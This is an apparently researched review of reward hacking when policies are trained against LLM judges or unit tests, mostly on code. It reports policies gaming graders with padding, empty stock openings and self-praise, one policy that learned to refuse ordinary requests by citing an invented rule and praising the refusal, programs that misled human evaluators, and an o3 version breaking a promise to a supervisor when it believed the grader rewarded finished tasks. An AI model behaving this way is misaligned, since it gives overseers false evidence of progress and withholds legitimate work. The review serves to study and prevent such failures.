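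The experiments tested bias toward four features: particular words, kind closing phrases such as blessings, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on either instruction-following tasks or health questions. It learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. It did not learn to use the closing phrases on the instruction tasks or the three-part format on the health questions, perhaps because it so rarely produced them there.

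The table shows when exploitation began in the other six. The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in successful and unsuccessful outputs during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful outputs.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
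| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy exploited the bias earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tends to accompany good work, because training reinforces both. But even the highest odds ratio, 1.09, is close to no association, so the results better support a slightly weaker claim, that features found mostly in poor outputs took much longer to spread. There were also only six runs, and the odds ratio leaves out how common a feature is to begin with, which mattered a great deal in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

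Once discovered, a feature spread faster if the model could produce it easily. In five of the six runs, the feature spread rapidly within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when told to use it, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The three models that had learned to exploit a bias did worse on both benchmarks than the model trained without the added bias. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, they scored between 23.7 and 27.3, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without the bias and 31.7 for the original model before training. On the health benchmark, the self-praising model fell below its starting score, and the other two improved less than the model trained without the bias.

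### Padding and empty answers

Some exploits are incompatible with good work. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped answering questions. Its outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them, even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

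Other judges made the same mistake. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 88% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 24%, GPT-4o 22% and o1 11%. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space 58% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the usual examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. Its average false positive rate on their test strings fell to 0.1%, and it still judged ordinary answers well.

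Such progress can be uneven. The newest judge that Lyu and colleagues used in training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 2026, rejected "Thought process:" on 97% of problems but accepted a lone "{" on 85%.

A policy that answers only "Solution" no longer solves the problem, so its accuracy collapses and a developer who looks at a few outputs will notice. Padding need not lower accuracy, because a policy can add the comments and unused helpers of program B to program A, which is broken, or to program C, which works. Retraining the judge is also harder with padding. An opening sentence alone is always a wrong answer, but a well-commented program may be correct, so a judge trained to reject comments would reject good programs too. The training data would need both working and broken padded programs, with correct labels.

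As an illustration, suppose half of a policy's attempts open with an assurance like B's, whether or not the program works. Suppose also that the judge reacts to it as GPT-4o reacted to the "correct code" comment on Python programs (acceptance up from 84.7% to 92.2% for correct ones and from 36.9% to 49.0% for wrong ones). The formula for the average advantage then gives these results on a hard and an easy task:

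| | Hard task (20% of programs correct) | Easy task (80% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without the comment | 46.5% | 75.1% |
| Accepted with the comment | 57.6% | 83.6% |
| Average advantage with the comment | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Share of extra acceptances that are wrong programs | 87% | 29% |

Training favors the comment only slightly, but by almost the same amount on both tasks. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, easy tasks stopped the empty answers because those answers competed with correct ones, which this comment doesn't do. Difficulty does change what else training reinforces, since most of the additional rewards on the hard task go to broken programs.

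Exposure and the CHERRL results also suggest that B's padding would be easy to learn. Language models already write comments and helper functions often, so nobody would need to seed them, and a model can easily produce more. Some kinds of padding might spread faster than others. Helper functions are common in good code, while B's claim to handle all edge cases is self-praise, which took longest to spread in CHERRL. But the delay may be shorter for code, because a boastful comment can't break a program the way an extra sentence can violate a formatting instruction.

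Lyu and colleagues trained policies on mathematics, Wang and colleagues trained them on instructions and health questions, and the collapsed run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* used a reasoning task. None of these policies was trained to write programs, so applying the results to code is an extrapolation. The nearest evidence on code in this line of work comes from CATCH, a coding test environment with deliberate loopholes. According to Lyu and colleagues, the policy's initial tendency to use a loophole and the difficulty of earning reward both affected when reward hacking began in CATCH. For padding, the closest case is still the Qwen Team's web pages, whose code grew more verbose as policies trained against judges.

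### Wrong programs that convinced people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that did use code. Ten students with Python experience judged whether programs for competition-style problems were correct. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests.

During training, Wen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem, rather than using an LLM judge or the students' verdicts. They chose this reward to imitate human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. After training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students' false positive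 rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Unlike program B, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than before training, so the students found them hard to follow and relied on their own tests, which many of the programs passed. The check was a couple of simple tests, and training had pushed the policy towards whatever they missed. A judge that only reads the code would miss other things. When Wen and colleagues used the full set of tests as the reward, correctness improved and the wrong programs misled people far less often. The coding result rests on only ten evaluators and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), but nine of the ten made more errors when judging the trained policy's programs.

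### Do judges that reason resist better?

Judges that reason at length before answering are more accurate on fixed test sets, so they might also be more reliable in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general instructions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. Some judges scored immediately and others reasoned first. They then trained policies against the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

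Every policy trained against a judge that scored immediately reached or approached that judge's maximum score of 9, while its score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a judge detailed criteria written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the best-scoring policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and add an assessment that praised the refusal. All 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy, an 8-billion-parameter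 model, to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

The reasoning judges were harder to exploit, but the policy learned a deception that also fooled stronger models. This is arguably worse for a developer, because checking with a second judge would have seemed to confirm the false progress. The praise at the end of each output resembles the assurance in program B, though a refusal is much easier to spot than a bug.

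The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set did little to predict which judges policies would learn to exploit. Two reasoning judges of the same size scored 85.9 and 85.1 out of 100, but only the first had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Policies trained against the first went on to earn high scores from gpt-oss-120b, while those trained against the second showed the same divergence as policies trained against judges that didn't reason. Judges that wrote about 40 tokens before scoring were also easier to exploit than those that wrote about 200.

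The late jump also suggests that a judge that holds up in a short experiment may fail in a longer one. The self-praise bias in CHERRL took more than 450 steps to emerge and this strategy took at least 700, while Lyu and colleagues' runs ended at 300.

### Policies that act on beliefs about the grader

A policy can learn a judge's bias by trial and error, when it produces a pattern by chance and the judge rewards it. A policy that has learned something about graders in general could skip this process and write whatever it expects the grader to like. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for this behaviour in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used four versions of o3 saved at different points of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

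They fine-tuned one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents according to which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) or ordinary loops. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

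$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when users prefer } f$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. For the main results, the researchers converted both rates to log-odds before subtracting, so they could compare styles that start out common with styles that start out rare.

The average gap in favour of the grader across 14 coding evaluations grew during training, whether the other side was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, which is evidence against the explanation that later versions just absorb documents better. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less consistent on longer programming exercises.

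The same method gave more serious results for honesty. In one coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader on list comprehensions was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

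The researchers planted these beliefs, so the results don't show that o3 expected graders to like comments or long programs. But they suggest a limit to predictions from exposure. If a policy comes to expect graders to like a certain style, it may start writing that way much more often, and a measurement of its habits from before training will then be out of date. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, a version of o3 found a grading script that checked for a particular piece of string-handling code. The model then added that code to a program that didn't need it.

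## When and why outputs grow longer during training

If a judge rewards padding, a policy's programs should get longer during training. But a rise in response length doesn't show whether the programs grew or why. The policy may be reasoning for longer before it writes the same code, or it may be adding code to handle cases that shorter programs missed.

### What a response contains

A response to a coding task can contain reasoning, an explanation for the user, comments, and executable code. Unit tests check only the code, while a language model judge that reads the program also sees the comments and perhaps the explanation. Some developers hide the reasoning from the judge. Because graders evaluate different parts of the response, training can lengthen one part and shorten another.

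Even within a program, line count is a poor measure of how much the code does. Program B has 12 lines, excluding blank ones. Five are comments or descriptions, four belong to functions that the program never calls, and three do the work. B is ten lines longer than the two-line program A, but the added lines fix nothing. Program C, the correct one, has only one more useful line than A.

In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a general model for English and Indian languages against a judge that saw its answers but not its reasoning. On test questions that called for a short phrase copied from a passage, the trained model began to wrap the phrase in a sentence, which added a median of 9 to 17 tokens. Its answers contained the right phrase about as often as before, but scores fell by 24 to 38 points because the measure penalizes extra words.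 The length of the hidden reasoning drifted separately, and in one version of the training it fell to zero. Although answers to the passage questions grew wordier, the model's code improved after training against the judge, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, rose by 13.2 points.

### Graders that pay for length

The idea that graders cause this growth comes from work on chat models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, describes older experiments on training from human preferences, in which Singhal and colleagues found that much of the gain in reward came from longer responses and traced this to the reward models. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call length a "survivor feature" because simple, visible traits survive better than subtle ones when a grader reduces many aspects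 of quality to one number. A policy can also add words more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *RLAR*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and chat, and changed the reward between runs. In one run, GPT-5 scored every answer. In another, the researchers designed a reward for each kind of task, such as unit tests for code and an exact match for mathematics. In the RLAR run, a language model chose or wrote a grading tool for each prompt, either a checking program or a specialized reward model. Four more runs each used a single trained grader. The table shows the average output length across all test sets and the change from the untrained model.

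| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 153 | 1,064 |
| GPT-5 judge | 203 (+33%) | 1,462 (+37%) |
| RLAR | 142 (−7%) | 986 (−7%) |
| Designed by the researchers | 77 (−50%) | 693 (−35%) |
| Skywork reward model, Llama version | 147 (−4%) | 845 (−21%) |
| Skywork reward model, Qwen version | 134 (−12%) | 1,192 (+12%) |
| Seed-X reward model | 90 (−41%) | 1,136 (+7%) |
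| Skywork critic | 107 (−30%) | 692 (−35%) |

Feng and colleagues write that the GPT-5 judge led to outputs 30% longer than those from partly rule-based rewards, but their own averages show outputs 43% and 48% longer than with RLAR, and more than twice as long as with the rewards the researchers designed. The 30% figure is closer to how much outputs grew compared with those of the untrained models.

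The GPT-5 result is good evidence that a strong judge can lengthen outputs, because it held for both models and the other rewards didn't have the same effect. But not every grader that reads text without running anything has this effect. With the four trained graders, outputs became shorter in six of eight runs. This fits the mixed results from tests on fixed answers, where some judges preferred longer answers and others shorter ones.

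It is also unclear how much of the extra length was waste. Qwen3-8B solved 6.3% of a set of LeetCode programming problems before training, 21.5% after training with the GPT-5 judge, and only 8.5% after training with the researchers' rewards, which used unit tests for code. The longer outputs it wrote under the GPT-5 judge may well have included useful reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote more under that judge, but its score on the same problems fell from 11.2% to 7.2%. The average lengths cover translation and chat as well as code, so they don't show whether the programs themselves got longer.

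### A loss that favours long wrong answers

Outputs can also grow when the grader is indifferent to length, because of how the training software turns advantages into updates. It does this through a formula called the loss. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each output before it averages over the group. If output i has advantage A_i and |o_i| tokens, each of its tokens gets the weight

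$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

In the earlier group of eight programs, the grader accepts two, so each rejected program has an advantage of −0.54. Suppose one rejected program has 200 tokens and another has 2,000.

| | Short wrong program | Long wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Tokens | 200 | 2,000 |
| Weight of each token | −0.0027 | −0.00027 |

When a short program and a long one both fail, training pushes down the probability of each token in the long program only a tenth as hard, including the tokens where the policy could have stopped but continued. The update therefore lowers the long program's probability less than it should.

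Dividing by length has the opposite effect on accepted programs. With an advantage of +1.62, each token of a 200-token program gets +0.0081 and each token of a 2,000-token program gets +0.00081, so training favours short correct answers. The bias therefore typically shows up as wrong answers growing longer. Kadam reports that Zichen Liu and colleagues, who identified the bias, found that it lengthens responses "especially for incorrect outputs".

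Developers can remove the difference by dividing every output in a group by the same number. In *ReLook*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write web pages and divided by the total number of tokens in the group. If the group held only the two programs above, the divisor would be 2,200 and every token would get about −0.00025. The long program would then be discouraged ten times as much in total as the short one, because it is ten times as long.

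This bias doesn't depend on a judge, so it could lengthen responses in training that uses only unit tests. It affects everything the policy writes, including reasoning, comments and code. But it can't by itself explain the differences between Feng and colleagues' runs, because those runs all used GRPO and differed in the reward.

Kadam's review, whose search ran to October 2026, names reward models that favor longer outputs and the GRPO bias as plausible sources of verbose code, but notes that neither was studied directly on code quality. Kadam also knows of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. Such side effects could easily go unnoticed, because only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they aimed to improve.

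### When the work needs more words, and when it needs fewer

Some growth is useful. A policy that learns to handle repeated numbers and short lists will move from program A to the longer program C. Longer reasoning can help too. In another version of their judge training, Raj and colleagues rewarded reasoning close to a target length. The model's reasoning became 60% shorter, and its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by more than 25 points, so much of the reasoning it cut had been helping it solve problems.

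But more reasoning doesn't always help. Kadam cites work by Chen and colleagues on overthinking, where models use a lot of computation on simple problems for little benefit. Xue and colleagues found that models often did just as well on standard programming tasks with somewhat fewer reasoning steps.

Training can also make responses much shorter while results improve. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language with an automatic proof checker. Given a formal specification of what the program must do, the model writes the code and the hints the checker needs to prove it correct for every input. The reward depends on how much of the proof succeeds. During training, the average response length fell from about 3,950 tokens to about 1,300, while the share of unseen tasks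 with a fully proved program rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

Ma and colleagues explain the fall in length by noting that the untrained model used tokens to restate the specification and narrate its intentions, neither of which earns reward. This is probably only part of the explanation, because a habit that doesn't affect the reward should persist through training. Narration was a disadvantage here because space was limited. The researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode after finding that it used up room the program needed, and the reward subtracted 0.25 for a turn in which the model took no valid action. The policy also needed fewer submissions per task, 1.98 late in training compared with 2.28 early on, but that change is far too small to account for the fall in length.

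The figures count whole responses, so the programs themselves may not have become shorter. Also, no matching run used an LLM judge. The result still shows that reinforcement learning for code doesn't have to lengthen responses, even on difficult tasks.

### Two direct measurements of growing code

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured code more directly in *RefineSVG*. They trained models to reproduce images as SVG, a format that describes a picture as a list of shapes. The model writes a first version, is shown how the resulting picture differs from the target, and writes a correction. The reward compares the corrected picture with the target image. It neither favours nor discourages long code, because a redundant shape hidden behind another one doesn't change the picture. They observed that models tended to accumulate such shapes during training, so they added an efficiency reward for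 code that stays close to the length of a reference solution.

The 3-billion-parameter model's responses grew to more than 6,000 tokens early in training without the efficiency reward, and later settled at about 1,500. With the reward, they settled at about 800, which Liu and colleagues report as a 49% reduction.

In the same work, the effect on the final SVG code was much smaller. After 100 training steps, the code averaged 394 tokens without the efficiency reward and 364 with it, a reduction of 8%. The pictures were slightly closer to their targets with the reward (similarity of 0.854 compared with 0.850), so the missing 30 tokens were probably padding. The two measurements differ partly because a response in training includes the first version as well as the correction, and because the training images were mostly complex. The 49% figure therefore describes response length, and the effect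 on finished code may be closer to 8%.

Even without the efficiency reward, the final code was far shorter than the roughly 8,900 tokens per picture the model averaged after its initial supervised training. The SVG results are therefore evidence that an efficiency reward removes some unnecessary code, but not that reinforcement learning makes finished programs longer, and no judge read the code.

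Kadam describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own earlier solutions. It tracks verbosity and structural erosion, the gradual decay of a program's organization, and both increased in most of the runs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and 2.0 times as eroded. Explicitly asking for good quality in the prompt improved the agents' initial code, but the code still deteriorated at the same rate.

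For example, an agent might have to extend program C to also find the third largest number. It could generalize the existing function, or copy it and change the numbers. Both solutions pass the tests, but copying doubles the code, and the next extension has to handle two functions. A slight tendency to copy would barely show in single-task training but could still cause serious problems after ten extensions.

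This growth happens while agents use a finished model, so it doesn't show whether training caused the habit or, if it did, which part of training was responsible. However, another study in Kadam's review found that models tend to write code that is "shorter yet more complicated" than reference solutions, which is one reason to be careful about rewarding programs just for being short.

### Length penalties

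A length penalty lowers the reward of long outputs. The details matter a great deal, especially what the penalty counts and where it begins.

ReLook multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the length L of the whole output, including planning text and any revised versions of the page:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & L < 12{,}000 \\ \dfrac{14{,}000 - L}{2{,}000} & 12{,}000 \le L \le 14{,}000 \\ 0 & L > 14{,}000 \end{cases}$$

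Li and colleagues introduced a length penalty to discourage repetition. An output of 13,000 tokens loses half its reward, and one of 14,000 loses all of it. This should stop outputs that run on endlessly, but it doesn't prevent ordinary padding, since a response of 3,000 tokens could triple in length without losing any reward. Their experiments removed other parts of the method one at a time but not the penalty, so its actual effect is unknown.

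RefineSVG's efficiency reward depends on r, the length of the generated code divided by the length of the reference code. It is 1 up to r = 1.5, falls along a cosine curve, and reaches 0 at r = 3:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\left(\pi \cdot \frac{r - 1.5}{1.5}\right)\right) \quad \text{for } 1.5 \le r \le 3$$

If the reference has 400 tokens, a solution gets full credit for length up to 600 tokens, half credit at 900 and none at 1,200 or more. This length term makes up a fifth of the total reward, and picture quality makes up the rest. The limit scales with the reference's length, so complicated pictures are allowed more code than simple ones. However, every task needs a reference solution of sensible length. The exact weight of the length term mattered little. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.3, the final code shrank from 373 to 347 tokens, and the similarity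 score fell only from 0.855 to 0.852.

Raj and colleagues tried three penalties on hidden reasoning, with very different results:

- A bonus for the shortest reasoning cut its average length from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score went up.
- A reward for reasoning near a target length caused the 60% cut and the loss on AIME.
- A penalty that applied only above a generous limit preserved the judge's score without pulling reasoning towards an artificial length. They adopted this one.

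The bonus had no natural stopping point because GRPO compares outputs within a group. The shortest output for a prompt earns the bonus whether the others contain 6,000 characters of reasoning or 60, so the pressure to shorten continues until there is no reasoning left to remove. The judge couldn't counteract this because it wasn't given the reasoning, and its rising score didn't reveal the problem. A one-sided limit treats all outputs below it the same. When every output in a group is below the limit, subtracting the group average cancels the penalty, and length no longer affects the update.

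Dividing by the standard deviation can make even a mild penalty too strong, because it magnifies tiny score differences between equally good programs. In a related training run, Raj and colleagues never divided by less than 0.05. With that rule, the programs that scored 0.90 and 0.91 in the earlier example would get advantages of −0.05 and +0.15 instead of −0.54 and +1.62.

### What a penalty leaves open

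A length penalty reduces the reward for long outputs, but it doesn't improve the judge's ability to recognize a broken program. If the judge is more likely to accept wrong programs that contain eight unused functions, a penalty may cancel the benefit of adding them, but the model can still use cues that add little length. None of the penalties above would do much to stop the two-word comment "Correct code", and longer variable names can sway a judge without adding a line.

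Training under a penalty might even favor such compact cues, since they earn more reward per token. This is a guess for code, but it would resemble Lyu and colleagues' mathematics runs, where a policy soon found another exploit after one was blocked.

Length penalties can also remove useful code. Suppose a judge overlooks the repeated numbers in program A and accepts both A and program C. A reward that always favors the shorter program then reinforces A, which is shorter but broken. Error handling and checks for unusual inputs are especially likely to be cut, because they add length and rarely affect the result of a simple test. Kadam's review describes policies that learned to write trivial code when their only reward was a single automated measure of quality. Li and colleagues had a related problem when they penalized revisions that made a web page worse. The policy began revising less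 often, and they dropped the penalty.

A length penalty still helps protect against runaway outputs and their cost. But if responses shrink after a developer adds one, the developer learns very little about whether the judge is still rewarding appearances.

### How to tell padding from useful code

Developers could start by measuring the length of reasoning, explanation, comments and code separately, on the same tasks throughout training. They should also separate correct outputs from wrong ones, using tests that don't affect the reward. The three causes of growth would then produce different patterns in these measurements, at least in the simplest cases.

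| Cause | Where growth should appear | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader pays for length | In parts the grader reads, in both correct and wrong outputs | Removing the padding before the judge reads the program |
| The loss favours long failures | Mostly in wrong outputs, in any part of the response | Dividing all outputs in a group by the same number |
| The task needs more work | Mostly in correct outputs on harder tasks | Only a limit that also lowers accuracy |

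These causes can act together, so the most convincing evidence would come from comparing training runs that start from the same policy and differ in only one respect. In one pair of runs, the same judge could grade either the full program or a version without comments and unused functions. Another pair could keep the reward the same and change only how the loss handles length. If programs grew only when the judge graded the full version, the judge would be the likely cause.

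Another check takes less work and can use programs from any existing run. A script deletes comments and uncalled functions and shortens long variable names. The developer then runs both versions on the same tests to confirm that they behave alike, and has the judge grade both. For program B, the stripped version would be three lines long and would fail on the same lists as before. If the judge accepts B but rejects the stripped version, the padding led it to accept B. Repeating this at several points in training would show whether the gap between the acceptance rates for original and stripped programs grows, which is more informative than total length.

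The script may remove necessary code unless the tests are thorough. In program C, the check that at least two distinct numbers remain matters only for lists such as [7]. If the test suite had no such list, the check would look like padding. For the same reason, the script shouldn't delete a line just because no test ran it.

Comments need a separate measurement, because they don't change what a program does but can still help the people who maintain it. A developer could ask programmers to fix or extend programs with and without the comments, and compare how long they take and how many mistakes they make. A score from the judge used in training can't replace this test. Kadam found a similar problem with repeatedly showing a model the complaints of an automatic code checker. This method beat picking the best of several attempts only on the checker's own count of problems, and an LLM judge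 rated the resulting code lower for every model tested.

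## What running tests blocks and what it lets through

A developer can strip padding out of programs before a judge reads them, but grading the programs with unit tests is simpler. Unit tests check only a program's results, so comments and unused functions can't affect the grade, which removes almost all of the reward for padding. However, a program can pass the tests and still be wrong.

### Why padding earns nothing

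The argument rests on two premises. One is that a test reward depends on a program only through what the program does on the test inputs. If those inputs are x₁ to xₙ, and p(x) is what program p does on input x, the reward has the form

$$R(p) = g\big(p(x_1), \dots, p(x_n)\big)$$

where g compares the results with the expected ones and turns the comparison into a number. The other premise is that padding leaves behaviour unchanged, which is true by definition. If p′ is a padded version of p, then p′(x) = p(x) for every input, and therefore R(p′) = R(p).

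Programs A and B therefore get the same reward from any set of tests, and the same advantage in GRPO. A judge that reacted to a reassuring comment as GPT-4o did would give that comment an average advantage of about +0.1. With tests, the average advantage is zero if the comment is equally common in working and broken programs, so the reward does not reinforce adding it.

In real training the first premise holds only approximately, because a grader usually measures more than results. For instance, most graders stop a program that runs too long. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, allows six seconds per test. Python ignores comments when it runs a program and needs almost no time to define a function that nothing calls, so B would hardly be slower than A.

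Speed matters more when it is part of the reward. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of machine learning on graphics processors. A wrong kernel scored 0. A correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, so a kernel that was twice as fast scored 2.3. Padding would lower this score a little if it took time to run and have no effect if it never ran.

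A cap on output length also discourages padding slightly, because a program that is cut off before it is complete will normally fail its tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, capped every output at 640 tokens. But a few added comments rarely push a program past such a limit.

The serious exception is a reward that combines test results with another score, such as a judge's rating of readability. Suppose the reward is the test result (0 or 1) plus a tenth of the judge's score. In a group where all eight programs pass, subtracting the group's average reward cancels out the test results, so the judge's scores determine the whole update. If the training software also divides by the standard deviation, the factor of a tenth cancels out too, and the judge has as much influence as if it were the only grader. Groups where every program passes become more common as the policy improves.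 A judge that sees only the explanation doesn't reward the code's length or appearance, but it can still encourage longer explanations.

Output length can still change when the grader runs the code. A GRPO loss that divides by length can make failed outputs longer under any grader, and comments can become more common if they happen to accompany working programs. Baronio and colleagues saw responses get shorter at first, then longer as the model attempted more sophisticated kernels.

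The conclusion is also limited because tests don't penalize padding either. A policy that starts with B's habits, perhaps because an earlier stage of training used a judge, can keep them through thousands of steps of test-based training while its programs improve. Developers who want shorter code need another way to encourage it. Baronio and colleagues tried a length penalty on responses but dropped it because the model got worse.

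### Four programs, two tests and a third

Suppose the second-largest-number task has only two tests: [1, 2, 3] should give 2, and [4, 9, 7] should give 7. Program D stores the answers to the tests the policy has learned, so it now holds these two answers instead of the previous three. The table shows what each program returns for these two lists and for a third that the policy has never encountered.

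| Program | [1, 2, 3] | [4, 9, 7] | [5, 5, 3], unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, broken) | 2 | 7 | 5, wrong |
| B (A with padding) | 2 | 7 | 5, wrong |
| C (correct) | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| D (stored answers) | 2 | 7 | None, wrong |

All four programs pass the first two tests. If a group of eight contains two copies of each, every reward is 1, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Only C passes the third test. With that test added, two of the eight programs pass all three, so each copy of C gets an advantage of +1.62 and each of the others gets −0.54.

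The extra test catches D only because it is unseen. If it stays in the suite for the rest of training, a later version of D may store the test's answer too. It also misses any mistake that its input doesn't trigger. A program that removed duplicates but left out C's check on length would pass all three tests and crash on [7].

### Writing tests that catch more

Many training sets are closer to the two tests above than to a thorough suite. In TACO, a collection of competition problems that researchers use for training, about 40% of problems have five tests or fewer. Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis*, describe a way to add more automatically:

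1. A language model reads the problem and writes a program that checks whether an input is legal, for example whether a list is within the permitted length.
2. The model writes a second program that generates inputs, including ordinary cases, edge cases and large or difficult ones.
3. The first program discards illegal inputs. A known correct solution then runs on the remaining ones to produce the expected outputs.
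4. To save time in training, the researchers keep only about 20 tests per problem, a fifth of the total. They favour tests that catch wrong programs, which they collect by having models of different sizes imitate programmers of different skill.

The language model never has to work out an expected output, a task that judges did badly when they wrote tests without running them, but every problem needs a correct solution in advance. The filtering in step 3 is also necessary, since about a quarter of the inputs were unusable even when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the generators.

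With DeepSeek-R1, the method produced tests for 92% of problems. The reduced suites accepted 5.3% of wrong programs, compared with 10.7% for TACO's original tests. This may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Ye and colleagues measured it on wrong programs made in the same way as the ones that guided the test selection. The reduced suites from a weaker, 3-billion-parameter model caught slightly fewer wrong programs than the original tests did.

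Ye and colleagues then trained four models of 7 billion parameters with GRPO. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Model | Before training | Original tests | Themis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.6 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 18.7 | 20.1 |

Training with the original tests raised scores by 2.8 to 8.0 points, and the better tests added another 0.6 to 1.4, so most of the benefit evidently came from having tests at all. All four models improved, but Ye and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so any one of these differences could be due to chance.

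The difference was larger on KodCode, a set of synthetic problems. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 of these problems, chosen at random, the reward quickly approached 1, but the LiveCodeBench score rose only from 15.9 to 16.4. They attribute this to false positives, since a test suite that accepts nearly everything leaves the advantages near zero. But easy problems would produce the same curve, and removing them along with poorly tested problems raised the score to 17.5. Changing only the tests on that filtered set is a fairer comparison, and it raised the score further, to 19.4.

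### How much harm wrong programs do when they pass

Zhang tested the effect of false positives more directly, and fixed the main analyses before collecting data. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and the tasks were 250 simple Python exercises from MBPP, a standard benchmark. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, while others replaced these with roughly a hundred per task from a later project, MBPP+. The runs were otherwise identical, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests.

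The weak tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward during training, which exaggerated the model's progress. But they did little harm to its actual progress. On new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests did only 0.2 points better, and Zhang put the statistical upper bound on that advantage at 0.75 points.

Some of the apparent false positives were correct programs. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faulty extra tests, illegal inputs, harmless differences in convention, or time and memory limits. A larger test suite can contain more of these mistakes.

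The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why so little went wrong. When a correct program and a broken one in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the broken one. But when every passing program in a group is broken, only wrong code gets a positive advantage. This happened in about 12% of the groups in which anything passed. Still, the share of false positives among rewarded programs didn't grow during training, or in follow-up runs of 800 steps with two other small models. The untrained models already made the same errors, and the tests only failed to correct them.

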